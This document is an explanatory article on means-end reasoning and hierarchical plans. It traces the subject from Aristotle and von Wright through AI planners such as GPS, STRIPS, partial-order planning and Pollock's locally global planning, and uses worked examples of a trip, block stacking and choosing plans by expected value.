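# Means-end reasoning and hierarchical plans in agents

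## What are means, ends and plans?

In means-end reasoning, an agent works out how to achieve something it wants but cannot achieve in a single step. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, an organisation, a robot or a piece of software. The reasoning usually produces a plan. An agent tends to hold a long plan in layers, with a few broad steps at the top ("fly to the city") and the details of each step underneath. Philosophers treat means-end reasoning as part of practical reasoning, the study of how agents work out what to do. Computer scientists call it planning, and Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, counts it among the most intensively studied forms of reasoning in artificial intelligence.

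### Aristotle on deliberation

The simplest model of means-end reasoning goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. In it, deliberation starts from an end that the agent does not question. A doctor takes healing as given and deliberates about how to achieve it, as an orator does with persuading. If several means would work, the agent looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, the agent asks what further means would bring that one about, and continues backwards until it reaches something it can do itself. It then acts, starting with the step it found last. Aristotle compares this to the way a geometer analyses a construction.

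Aristotle's *Metaphysics* gives an example of means-end reasoning, which Thomason sets out as a chain. A doctor wants to heal a man. Balanced humours would heal him, heat would balance his humours, and rubbing would heat him, so the doctor rubs him. The medicine is outdated, but most later accounts start from this form of reasoning.

The search can also fail. If the agent reaches a step that is impossible, such as getting money it needs but cannot obtain, it gives up the search. Aristotle counts what friends could do on the agent's behalf as possible "in a sense". People don't deliberate about things their own efforts cannot affect, such as the solstices, the chance discovery of treasure or, for a Spartan, the best constitution for the Scythians. Nor do they deliberate about whether the object in front of them is bread, because they can perceive that. Aristotle remarks that if perception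 did not settle such questions, deliberation would go on to infinity.

Aristotle's best-known sentence on the subject is "We deliberate not about ends but about means." This looks too strong. People do deliberate about whether to become doctors, and Hitchcock's *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* points to addicts who recognise that they would be better off without the desire they have. A defender of Aristotle can reply that the would-be doctor is asking what would contribute to some wider end, such as a good life, and is therefore still reasoning about means. Aristotle himself says that the mark of practical wisdom is deliberating well about what contributes to the good life in general. Either way, deciding what to aim at is different from deciding how to get it, and means-end reasoning is the second. The agent holds the end fixed, at least for the time being, and judges everything else by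 whether it serves that end, so a burglar's plan can be very good as a plan even though its end is bad.

### Ends, subgoals and means

An *end*, or goal, is a state of affairs that an agent sets out to bring about, not just one it wants. Aristotle notes that people can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but choose only what they think their own efforts could achieve.

A *means* is an action, or a structured set of actions, that brings about an end or helps to. In everyday speech, people also call tools means, so both a key and the act of turning it count as means of opening a door. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright observes in *‘Good’ and ‘Must’* (1963) that a key would not be a means to anything if nobody used it, which is a reason to treat actions as the basic case.

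Most of the ends an agent pursues at any given moment serve a further end. In *The Good of Man* (1963), von Wright calls these intermediate ends and contrasts them with ultimate ones. His test for telling them apart is to keep asking the agent why it is doing what it does, and the last answer it can give names the ultimate end. An intermediate end is more commonly called a *subgoal*, a state that an agent pursues because reaching it helps to reach a further end. Whether a state is a subgoal or an ultimate end depends on why the agent pursues it. For example, one person may seek amusement for its own sake, while another may seek it in order to relax, and relax in order to get back to work.

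Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2006), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, list it among the ordinary features of means-end talk that an end in one context may be a means in another. This needs a small qualification, since an end is a state and a means is an action. When someone calls rest a means to better work, the means, strictly, is the resting, and the rested state is a subgoal. Hughes and colleagues' logic also treats actions and states as different kinds of thing, and they accept that it therefore cannot make an end literally identical with a means.

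### Heating the hut

Means differ in how closely they are connected to their ends. The standard example comes from von Wright's *On Norms In General* (1963). A man wants to make a hut habitable, and it will not become habitable unless he heats it, so he ought to heat it.

The second statement is a fact about the conditions in which human beings can live, and it holds whether or not anybody wants to live in the hut. It bears on what the man should do only when combined with what he wants. In *Practical Inference*, Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018) find the example logically interesting because it moves from a necessity in the physical world to a necessity for an agent.

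Heating the hut is a *necessary* means here because the agent cannot achieve the end without it. It may well not be a *sufficient* means, one that will bring about the end if the agent performs it, because a warm hut with no water may still be uninhabitable. A means can also be sufficient without being necessary. Lighting a stove might be sufficient to heat the hut, but it is not necessary if an electric heater would also work.

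Hughes and colleagues add a weaker relation, which they call weak sufficiency, for an action that *may* bring about the end. Most means in daily life are probably of this kind, since stoves go out and trains break down. (Exact definitions of all three need a logic of actions.)

The distinction explains why the doctor's chain and the hut example feel so different as arguments. On the medical theory in question, rubbing the patient is sufficient to heat him, but a hot bath may be too. The doctor who concludes "so I'll rub him" has made a choice his premises did not force on him, and Thomason points out that a straightforward translation of the chain into propositional logic is invalid. The man with the hut, by contrast, can only heat it or give up on making it habitable.

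Whether a means is necessary also depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose someone explains that a man is running down the street to catch a train. As von Wright says in *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, this leaves open why he did not take a taxi. The explanation is complete once we learn that there was no taxi in sight, or that he had no money for the fare, because running was then his only means of catching the train.

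### A trip to a meeting

An agent that must be at a meeting in another city at 9:00 on Friday can fly or take a train. Either way, it must book, reach the airport or station, travel, and find the venue. While both services run, neither the flight nor the train is necessary, but a strike at the airport could make the train necessary. Leaving home before 9:00 on Friday is necessary in any case. No single step is sufficient, but all of them together are sufficient if nothing goes wrong.

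Suppose the agent settles on the train. Its plan might look like this:

```
Get to the meeting by 9:00 on Friday, by train
├── Book the journey
│   ├── Pick a train that arrives by 8:15
│   └── Pay for the ticket
├── Reach the station
│   ├── Take the bus to the station
│   └── Walk to the platform
├── Travel to the city
│   ├── Board the train
│   └── Get off at the right stop
└── Find the venue
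    ├── Look up the address
    └── Walk there
```

A *plan*, in the broad sense, is a structure like this one, made up of actions and subgoals with an order and sometimes conditions, and intended to achieve an end. The eight entries on the lowest level are *primitive actions*, which the agent can perform without further planning. The entries above them are *high-level actions*, each of which takes several primitive actions to carry out. The subgoals do not appear in the diagram, but every branch leads to one: having a ticket, standing on the platform, being in the city, being in the room.

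The tree shows two relations. The lines from an action to the entries under it show how the agent carries that action out, and the order of the branches shows which steps must come before others. Von Wright draws a related contrast. He says that going by bus and going by train are two *ways* of reaching a destination, and he does not regard the link between the going and the arriving as causal. Climbing a ladder to fetch a book from the top shelf is a preparation that the fetching causally requires. Booking the ticket resembles climbing the ladder, since the agent cannot board without it, even though it brings the agent no closer to the city.

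A plan's *horizon* is how far ahead it reaches, measured in either steps or time. The trip has a horizon of eight steps if we count primitive actions, or four if we count branches. Its horizon in time is four days if the agent books at 9 a.m. on Monday. The two measures can differ greatly. Someone who plants an oak for its timber does an afternoon's work but plans decades ahead, while a chess player in a fast game may think a dozen moves ahead and cover only a few minutes. A claim that one agent "plans further ahead" than another therefore means little without a unit.

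### How small is a primitive action?

The tree can stop at "pay for the ticket" even though paying involves smaller actions, such as typing a card number, which in turn involves moving fingers. An action is "primitive" if the agent does not have to plan how to carry it out, so which actions are primitive depends on the level of description and on the agent. Aristotle says that we do not deliberate about how to write the letters of the alphabet, since we are in no doubt about it, but a child who is learning to write may have to.

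Hitchcock makes a similar point about how people describe their actions. They speak of telephoning someone to ask a question, but when they decide to call, it may be somewhat indeterminate which bodily movements the call will involve. The gap between description and execution can be large. Most cooks crack an egg into a bowl with hardly any conscious thought, but Thomason notes that this task became a benchmark problem for researchers who try to formalise common-sense reasoning, and that the reasoning it requires proved complex. Cracking an egg may therefore be a primitive action for the cook but a serious planning problem for the designer of a kitchen robot.

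Philosophers disagree about whether dividing actions into smaller actions ever reaches a bottom level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* contrasts several positions. Michael Thompson holds that every action has smaller actions as its parts. Candace Vogler allows that there may be "atomic" actions, perhaps including blinking, with no parts that are themselves actions. Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man who, in moving his arm up and down, is also operating a pump, conveying water to a house and poisoning the people in it. She would treat moving the arm as the bottom level, because although he flexes his muscles in order to move it, the flexing is not normally a further thing that he intentionally does. An agent can plan without settling this dispute. Even if Thompson is right, it has to stop dividing actions somewhere, and it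 can stop at those it already knows how to perform.

### Three things called a plan

The word "plan" has at least three uses, and it is easy to slide between them.

In much of computer science, a plan is a *sequence of actions*. Thomason describes the problem of getting to the airport in these terms. The agent knows which actions it can take, what each requires and brings about, and the relevant features of its present situation. In the simplest version of the task, it must find a sequence of actions that gets it from that situation to the airport. Such a sequence can exist without anyone intending to follow it, as when a travel website lists a dozen ways to get to the Friday meeting.

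A plan can also be a structure of intentions that an agent *has*. The agent in the example may have worked out both the flight and the train journey in full, but in this sense it plans to take only the train. Hitchcock credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with arguing that such intentions are more than a combination of desires and beliefs. Intentions that result from one piece of reasoning are used in the next, where they rule out some options, even while some steps of the plan are undecided. Von Wright gives an everyday example in *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*. A man wants to leave town by the day after tomorrow and sees that he must finish some work tomorrow to be free to go. Having decided today to do it, he declines an invitation to lunch, although he has not yet begun the work.

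A *policy*, finally, is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in. A policy for the trip might have the agent wait if it is on the platform and the train is on time, go to the airport if it is on the platform and the train is cancelled, and phone to apologise if it is still at home at 8:59 on Friday. The three differ when the train is cancelled. The original sequence no longer leads to the meeting. The agent probably still intends to be there, so it looks for another means. The policy already specifies what to do, but to build it the agent had to work out actions for a great many situations that will never arise.

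Hitchcock uses "policy" to mean a type of plan that an agent carries out whenever certain conditions hold, such as crossing a street only when it is safe. He treats an ordinary plan as a policy that an agent adopts for one occasion, and a single action as a plan with only one component. A policy in his sense can leave most situations uncovered, whereas a policy in computer science has to cover them all.

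## How does an agent find the means to an end?

Aristotle's doctor already knows what each treatment does, so his search for a means is short. Most agents have far more possible actions than they could examine, and an action that helps with one part of a goal may spoil another. Since the 1950s, researchers writing planning programs have had to handle both difficulties explicitly, and their procedures show in detail how a search for means can work.

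### Reducing differences

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to work on any problem that a user could state precisely enough. An early account of it is Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS used a method called *means-ends analysis*, which runs as a loop:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and list the differences.
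2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Find an operator (a type of action) that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1. If they don't, make the unmet preconditions the next subgoal and run the same procedure on that.

The best-known illustration is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop that one is needed, and can do so by telephone. So the parent starts by making a phone call, even though the call itself doesn't bring the child any closer to the school.

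GPS could also solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a spare peg. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. The player can move it only if nothing lies on top of it and the target peg is empty, so the two smaller discs must go to the spare peg first. Before the middle disc can go there, the smallest must move to the target peg, which the player can do at once.

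The solution depends heavily on how the differences are ranked. A player who treated the smallest disc as the most important would put it on the target peg and leave it there, where it would block the other two. A person had to give GPS this ranking, along with a table of which operators reduce which differences. Even with that help, GPS did not get far beyond puzzles and formal proofs, because the number of sequences to consider grew too quickly.

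### Describing what an action does

Before a program can look for an action that reduces a difference, it needs a description of what each action requires and changes. The most influential format comes from Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, whose title is the name of a planning program (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). They wrote it for Shakey, a robot cart about the size of a small refrigerator that rolled between rooms and pushed boxes around. A STRIPS action has three parts, which are its *preconditions*, a *delete list* of facts that stop being true when the agent performs it, and an *add list* of facts that become true. For pushing a box from place *m* to place *n*, they are:

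| Part | Facts |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is at *m*. The box is at *m*. |
| Delete list | The robot is at *m*. The box is at *m*. |
| Add list | The robot is at *n*. The box is at *n*. |

To work out the state after an action, the program takes the old state, removes everything on the delete list and puts in everything on the add list. Written as sets, with s for the old state:

new state = (s − Del) ∪ Add

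This rule assumes that an action changes only what its two lists mention. If the robot pushes one box, the other boxes stay where they are, but this does not follow logically from a description of the push. Someone who describes actions in ordinary logic would have to state separately, for each action, everything that it leaves alone. This is the *frame problem*. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson recall that they could not solve it in logic and adopted the assumption to get round it. They regard the assumption as arguably the main technical contribution of the work, but they also call their solution "vague and flawed".

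Fikes and Nilsson took the search strategy for STRIPS from GPS. The program tried to prove that the goal was true in the current state. If the proof failed, it treated the unfinished proof as the "difference" and looked for actions whose add lists would let the proof continue. The preconditions of those actions became subgoals. A person no longer had to write a table of differences, because the program could match goals against add lists directly.

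### Working backward from the goal

A purer version of the backward reasoning in Aristotle's chain is *goal regression*, which asks what would have to be true just before an action for the goal to be true just after it. Let G be the set of facts that the agent wants to be true. The action must add at least one of them and must not delete any of them. If it passes both tests, what must be true beforehand is:

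(G − Add) ∪ Pre

The agent removes from G the facts that the action makes true and adds the action's preconditions. Any other fact in G must be true before the action, since the action won't make it true. The agent repeats this procedure on the new set until it reaches a set of facts that are already true.

Take the trip to the meeting, with some of its smaller actions grouped together. The goal is the single fact "at the venue".

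| Action | Adds | Deletes | Preconditions | What must hold before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the venue | At the venue | At the city station | At the city station; have the address | At the city station; have the address |
| Take the train | At the city station | On the home platform | On the home platform; have a ticket | Have the address; on the home platform; have a ticket |
| Go to the platform | On the home platform | At home | At home | Have the address; have a ticket; at home |

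The train ride adds "at the city station", which therefore drops out in the second row. It does nothing about the address, so "have the address" stays on the list until the agent deals with it by looking the address up. After three steps the agent is back at home with two things left to arrange. It found the actions in reverse, and will perform them from the bottom of the table to the top. (The example ignores the 9:00 deadline, because basic STRIPS actions take no time.)

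The ban on deleting goals matters when the agent has two goals at once. If it also had to be at home on Friday morning to let in a plumber, it could not use "go to the platform" as the last step before a state in which it must be at home, because that step would take it away from home.

In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, John Pollock describes the procedure using conditionals of the form "doing A in circumstances C would achieve G". An agent that wants G looks for such a conditional, finds a plan for getting into C, and adds A to the end of that plan. If C already holds, the plan is just A.

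Working backward helps because it keeps the agent focused on the goal. An agent at home on Monday could make tea, ring a friend or repaint the hall. A program that tried every possible action would have to consider all of these and whatever could follow them, even though few actions would get the agent to the venue.

The sets in the last column have a second use once the trip is under way. Shakey's actions often turned out differently from the plan, and Fikes and Nilsson describe a monitor that used regression to find what had to be true after each step for the remaining steps to succeed. On the home platform, for example, the traveller needs the address and a ticket but can ignore the state of the kitchen. The monitor checked these sets backwards from the goal. If a colleague gives the traveller a lift straight to the venue, the check shows that the goal is already true and the remaining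 steps can be skipped. If the ticket has blown away, the check finds an earlier point from which the plan can resume. If none of the sets holds, the agent has to plan again.

### The Sussman anomaly

Goals often have several parts. Gerald Sussman, in his doctoral research in the 1970s, found a small problem in which dealing with the parts one at a time fails. It involves three blocks and a table. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

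```
Start            Goal

                  A
C                 B
A    B            C
```

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. Suppose the agent starts with A on B. It moves C to the table and puts A on B, which completes that part. But then it cannot put B on C, because A is on B. It has to take A off, put B on C and then put A back, for a total of five moves.

Starting with the goal of B on C is even worse, taking seven moves in total. The agent lifts B onto C, but C is still on top of A. To free A, it has to move B and then C to the table. It can then put A on B, but B is no longer on C, so it needs three more moves to take A off, put B on C and put A back.

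The agent can reach the goal in three moves: put C on the table, put B on C, and put A on B. The first and third moves are steps toward getting A on B, while the second gets B on C. An agent that insists on finishing one subgoal before starting the other can't produce this plan, whichever subgoal it starts with.

Goal regression can solve the anomaly if the agent regresses both parts of the goal together. The agent starts from the last move, A onto B, then chooses B onto C as the move before it and C to the table as the move before that, which brings it to the starting position. The mistake is to plan for one part while ignoring what the other part needs. STRIPS could make a related mistake because, when it looked for useful actions, it matched goals against add lists and ignored delete lists. Fikes and Nilsson therefore call that matching only a heuristic, a rule of thumb that can misdirect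 the search.

One weakness of regression is that a program may spend a long time looking for a way to reach a state that cannot exist. Suppose the agent guesses that the last move puts B onto C. Just before that move, A must already be on B, and B must have nothing on top of it. No arrangement of blocks meets both conditions, but the regression rule allows the move because the move deletes neither part of the goal.

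### Leaving the order open

The agent in the blocks problem has trouble because it decides the order of its actions too early. *Partial-order planning* avoids this by letting the agent choose actions without putting them in a fixed sequence. The planner records an ordering only when there is a reason for it.

To do this safely, the planner must record why each action is in the plan. A *causal link* shows that one action supplies a condition that another action needs. In the trip, for example, a link runs from "pay for the ticket" to "take the train" and protects the condition "have a ticket". A *threat* is a third action, such as returning the ticket for a refund, that would delete the condition and could still fall between the two. The planner can remove a threat by ordering the third action before the one that supplies the condition or after the one that needs it. If neither is possible,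 it has to go back and change an earlier choice.

In the blocks example, the planner treats the starting position as a dummy action called "start", which supplies every fact that is initially true.

1. To get B on C, the planner adds the move "B onto C". This needs B to be clear, which is true at the start, so the planner draws a causal link from "start" to the move.
2. To get A on B, it adds "A onto B". This would make B no longer clear, so it threatens the link from step 1. Nothing can come before "start", so the planner orders "A onto B" after "B onto C".
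3. "A onto B" needs A to be clear, and C is on top of A. The planner adds "C to the table".
4. "C to the table" needs C to be clear, which is also true at the start. But "B onto C" would end that, so it threatens the new link, and the planner orders it after "C to the table".

The resulting plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The planner derived each part of this order by removing a threat.

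Partial-order planning also separates choosing an action from deciding when the agent will perform it. A simple regression planner makes both decisions at once, so it may have to try each unmet subgoal in turn as the next one to work on. A partial-order planner can work on any unmet subgoal next, because it must eventually address them all and its choice does not settle the order of the actions. It therefore usually has fewer alternatives to examine at each point, although it must do more checks for threats.

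In some finished plans, the order of certain steps is still open, which can be an advantage. Pollock gives the example of someone baking bread who must turn on the oven and fetch the flour. If the plan does not settle which comes first, the baker can begin with whichever is nearer. Similarly, the traveller can look up the address before or after paying for the ticket.

### Pollock's objection

All these procedures start from a list of what each action requires and what it does, which somebody has to write. Pollock argues in *Planning Agents* that much of the real thinking happens in writing this list, because the human operator reasons about the consequences of actions and gives the program only the results. He describes two problems with this.

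The *qualification problem* is that an operator cannot list every precondition for an action to succeed. Pollock can usually feed his cat by opening a can, emptying it into a bowl and putting the bowl in front of the cat. This won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, is in a coma or has been frightened by the dishwasher, and there is no end to such exceptions. Each selection of exceptions to include produces a different STRIPS action.

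The *ramification problem* is that any of the effects we normally leave out of a plan could turn out to matter. Striking a match, for example, displaces some air, uses up the match and very slightly illuminates Alpha Centauri. Feeding a cat makes it a little heavier, which we can normally ignore. But if the cat is balanced on a board that would collapse under the extra weight, the plan needs a step for moving the cat or reinforcing the board.

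People handle both problems by considering exceptions and side effects only when their planning gives them a reason to. An operator who has to consider them in advance must already know roughly what the plan will involve. Pollock concludes that the planner is then unnecessary.

That conclusion is too strong. The description of moving a block is the same for three blocks or three hundred, and someone who can write it in a minute may not know how to rearrange three hundred blocks efficiently. The same is true of trucks and warehouses. Pollock's objection is much stronger against the idea that such a program could plan for an agent in the open world, where nobody can say beforehand which facts will matter.

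### Assuming that subplans do not interfere

Pollock thinks the usual safety check is also impossible for such an agent. Planners that split a goal into parts make a subplan for each part and combine them. Before proposing the combined plan, they check that no step in one subplan destroys something another needs. This check is feasible if the program can look up every relevant effect in a table.

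Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, considers an agent that has to work out the effects of its actions by reasoning. Even if the agent used only standard first-order logic, which can express general statements about "all" and "some", no procedure could settle in every case whether a given effect follows from what it knows. A systematic search will eventually find a proof that two subplans interfere if they do, but if they don't, the search may go on forever without the agent being able to rule out interference. An agent that waited for proof that its subplans don't interfere might therefore never act.

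Pollock's alternative is to plan *defeasibly*, which means drawing conclusions while being prepared to withdraw them. The agent assumes that its subplans do not interfere with each other, combines them, and provisionally accepts the result. It then looks for interference. If it finds any, it withdraws the plan and tries to repair it. If it has found none by the time it needs to act, it carries out the plan.

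In the blocks problem, the agent would make one subplan for A on B (C to the table, then A onto B) and another for B on C (B onto C). It would combine them and provisionally accept the result. It might then notice that putting A on B too early would stop it from moving B, and repair the plan by moving B before A. This resembles partial-order planning, and Pollock modelled the plans in his system, OSCAR, on those of partial-order planners. But Pollock's agent can use its plan before it has finished checking it, whereas a conventional planner has to wait.

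This lets the agent act in a world it knows only in part. It can also focus its thinking on questions that arise from its plan, so it doesn't need to know every fact about cats and boards beforehand. People behave in a similar way. Someone who plans to collect a parcel and then catch a train doesn't try to prove that the parcel will fit through the ticket barrier.

An agent that follows this rule for splitting goals will sometimes carry out a plan whose parts interfere, because it ran out of time before it noticed. That is usually acceptable for a trip to a meeting, but the rule would be a poor one for ordering the steps of a reactor shutdown. The rule doesn't settle how long the agent should keep looking for interference, which depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how much time the agent has. The agent must also keep track of which assumptions its plan rests on, or it won't know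 what to withdraw when one fails.

A conventional planner's guarantee, however, covers only the effects listed in the table. If the table omits the fact that feeding the cat makes it heavier, the planner can prove that its plan works and the board will still collapse. Pollock's approach therefore has the advantage unless people can be confident in the table, in which case conventional planning is the better choice.

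### Searching forward with a simplified problem

In the late 1990s many researchers returned to forward search, which regression had seemed to make obsolete. Their programs start from the current state and try out the available actions until they reach the goal. The old objection was that forward search wastes time on irrelevant actions. These programs avoid most of that waste by using a *heuristic*, here an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to explore the most promising states first.

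Drew McDermott took an important early step in 1996, when he described greedy regression. His planner searched forward through states and used means-ends reasoning to estimate how much work remained in each one. It reasoned backward from the goal, looking for actions that would achieve each unmet goal and preferring those whose preconditions were closest to being true. It then did the same for any preconditions that were still unmet. The estimate ignored the possibility that one of these actions might undo the work of another, and the forward search handled those interactions.

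Other researchers, including Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, and Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, turned this into a general method. They simplified the original problem by removing every delete list, so that whatever becomes true stays true. In the simplified problem, a traveller who goes to the city still counts as being at home. Since no action can undo anything, a program can quickly find some plan for the simplified problem, and the number of actions in that plan serves as the estimate.

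The blocks example shows how well this can work. For each of the three legal first moves, the table compares the shortest remaining plan in the simplified problem with the shortest remaining plan in the real one.

| First move | Moves left if nothing is ever deleted | Moves really left |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

With this estimate, the agent picks the right move, even though moving B onto C is the only move that achieves part of the goal immediately. The estimate for moving B onto C is one move too low because the simplified problem leaves out that the agent must take B off C to free A and later put it back.

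Forward search also works only with complete descriptions of states the agent could reach, so it never spends time on the impossible states where regression can get stuck.

The estimates become misleading when a problem depends on resources that run out. If the heuristic ignores deletions, a traveller with enough cash for one ticket can buy three, and a truck can cross a continent on one tank of fuel. The real search will reject such plans, but it may explore many dead ends first because the heuristic does not identify them.

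Forward search with heuristics was still a standard approach in 2025, when Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp asked language models to write heuristics as short Python programs, each for one kind of problem. They ran the best of these programs inside an ordinary forward search, which solved more of the test problems than it did with the leading general-purpose heuristics. The planner still received the preconditions and effects of every action ready-made, whereas Pollock wanted agents to work these out for themselves.

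## How should an agent choose between rival plans?

A search for means often finds several plans that would each work. In the running example, the agent could take either the plane or the train to the Friday meeting. To choose between them, it has to compare each plan's likely results with the resources the plan would require.

### Expected value

Classical decision theory, which deals with choosing single actions under uncertainty, offers a simple rule. The agent lists the possible outcomes of an action, gives each a number for how good it is (its *utility*), and weights that number by how probable the outcome is if the agent performs the action. The total is the action's *expected value*:

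EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O given A)

The obvious way to choose between plans is to treat each plan as one large action. The agent calculates each plan's expected utility by adding up the utilities of all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and takes the plan with the highest total.

Suppose the agent values arriving on time at 60 and arriving late at 20, on a scale that also measures money and trouble.

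| | Plane | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving on time (worth 60) | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of arriving late (worth 20) | 5% | 30% |
| Average value of the outcome | 58 | 48 |
| Cost | 28 | 23 |
| Expected value | 30 | 25 |

The plane wins, although it costs more. If the train were on time in more than 82.5% of cases, the train would win.

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock agrees that agents should evaluate plans and not just single actions. He imagines an agent that has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. Carrying both at once might damage the springs. Suppose each delivery adds 50 in value, each trip subtracts 10, and overloading the truck subtracts another 20 on average. Taking either metal alone is then worth 40, and taking both at once is worth 70. An agent that picked the best single action would therefore overload the truck. Two separate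 trips are worth 80, but the agent can see this only by evaluating them together.

### Pollock's case against the best plan

Pollock nevertheless rejects the rule that an agent should adopt the plan with the highest expected value, partly because plans differ in scope. An office robot, for example, has to deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices, and office 1 is easier to reach. Delivering to office 1 therefore has a higher expected value than delivering to office 2. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery may have a higher value than only delivering to office 1, because it includes the recharge. Delivering to office 1 and recharging has a higher value still, and some longer plan has a higher value than that. If an agent may adopt a plan only when no rival has a higher expected value, it will hardly ever be able to adopt one.

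The same thing can happen with the trip. Taking the train and having dinner with a friend in the city might be worth 35, which is more than the 30 for taking the plane. This is no reason to take the train, since the agent could also fly and have dinner.

The robot could compare only plans that have the same goals, but it would still have to decide which goals to include, and a plan for those goals may affect others that it left out. Pollock considers a similar rule, which bars an agent from merging unrelated plans, and objects that the two-trip plan for the gold and silver is such a merger. His objection doesn't rule out comparing only plans with the same goals, because the one-trip and two-trip plans have the same two goals and the robot can compare them directly.

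Pollock's second reason is that plans affect each other's value. Recharging a battery is worth little if the agent is about to replace it. Delivering a parcel takes more driving if an earlier plan has taken the truck to the other side of town. A new plan can also ruin an old one, and the agent can't discover this from the new plan's expected value alone.

An agent could avoid both problems by comparing only *universal plans*, which cover everything it might do for the rest of its existence. Nobody can add goals to such a plan, and no other plans remain outside it to interfere. Pollock's third objection is that no realistic agent could find the best universal plan. Even an agent that distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far more than Pollock's figure of 10⁷⁸ for the number of elementary particles in the universe.

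Pollock also describes a much smaller problem with 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. A push costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are probably greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button and can pay $1 to look at the table between pushes. Everyone he gave the problem to quickly saw that they should push each button once and never look. The first push on a block gains $53 on average, while a second push on a block that is still there gains only $8, because that block must be greasy. Pollock reports that none of the planning programs he had surveyed a few years earlier could solve the problem. He suggests that people can solve it partly because they ignore the huge number of situations that their own plan will never lead to.

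Pollock's argument from scope shows that a longer plan can almost always be better than a limited one. But if an agent has a finite life and finitely many things it could do, some universal plan must be at least as good as any other. His separate objection to looking for that plan is the amount of computation the search would take.

### Improving a master plan

Pollock's alternative, which he calls *locally global planning*, uses one large plan to judge small ones. The agent makes *local plans*, each for a few goals, as the need arises. Its *master plan* is the combination of all the local plans that it has adopted and not yet carried out. A local plan is worth what it adds to the master plan M, which Pollock calls its *marginal expected value*:

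MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M)

Suppose the agent's master plan is worth 100 before the agent decides how to travel. The master plan includes a plan to finish a report before 9:00 on Friday. The finished report is worth 50, and the agent has a 90% chance of finishing it if it stays at home, so that plan contributes 45. The agent's other plans contribute 55 and are unrelated to the trip. The agent can work for most of the train journey, but flying would leave it little time for the report.

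| | No trip | Plane | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip, valued alone | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Chance of finishing the report | 90% | 50% | 84% |
| Value of the plan for the report | 45 | 25 | 42 |
| Other plans | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Master plan | 100 | 110 | 122 |

The plane adds 10 and the train adds 22, so the agent should take the train, even though the plane is the better plan on its own. In *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans*, Horty and Pollack (2001) likewise judge a new option against the agent's existing plans.

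The agent can reach this answer without evaluating everything it intends to do. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, thinks a sophisticated agent might have 1,000 local plans of ten steps each, and nobody could calculate the value of a 10,000-step plan directly. He proposes that the agent assume its plans don't affect each other and add up their separate values, just as his planners assume that subplans don't interfere. On that assumption, the agent would at first expect 130 with the plane and 125 with the train, and choose the plane. When it notices the clash with the report, it evaluates the trip and the report together. Together they are worth 55 with the plane and 67 with the train, and the agent doesn't need to re-evaluate its other plans.

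Sometimes the agent must drop one plan to make room for another. Pollock's example is a robot truck that has planned to fill up at one petrol station and then learns of a cheaper one. Adding the new plan without dropping the old one would send the truck to both stations. He therefore states his principle for *changes*, each of which can remove some local plans and add others. A change is rational if and only if it would raise the master plan's expected value. In the plane and train example, if the agent had adopted the plane before noticing the clash, replacing it with the train would be a change worth 12.

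### Getting stuck

An agent that improves its master plan in small steps may reach a point where every small step makes things worse, although a better plan exists. Suppose the agent with the gold and silver has adopted the plan to carry both on one trip, worth 70. If it replaces that plan with a trip for the gold alone, the value falls to 40, and the same is true of the silver. If it keeps the first plan and adds a separate trip for the gold, it loses 10 on a trip that achieves nothing. An agent that changed one plan at a time would therefore keep overloading its truck instead of making two separate trips.

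To improve, the agent has to drop the single trip and add both separate trips at once, which raises the value from 70 to 80. Pollock's principle permits this because a change can involve any number of plans. But the right change is hard to find, since an agent with 300 local plans could combine them in about 10⁹⁰ ways, the same number that made universal plans infeasible.

Pollock proposes letting each new local plan guide the search. The agent looks for adopted plans that interfere with the new one and revises them together. In the truck case, it thinks of taking the gold alone, sees that this makes the single trip pointless, drops it, and then notices that it needs a second trip for the silver. This works if the agent finishes the revision before comparing values. If it compares them after planning only the trip for the gold, it will see a drop from 70 to 40 and abandon the revision.

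Some improvements need much larger joint changes. Moving to another country may be a good idea only if a family changes its jobs, home and schools together, and each of those changes might be a mistake by itself. Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, warn that an agent that makes only local changes may end up with a worse plan. They propose that it revise part of a plan only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of working out the revision, compared with keeping that part or starting again. Pollock's principle ranks master plans without counting the effort of finding them, so it needs a condition like this to keep an agent from spending a day working out a change that saves a minute.

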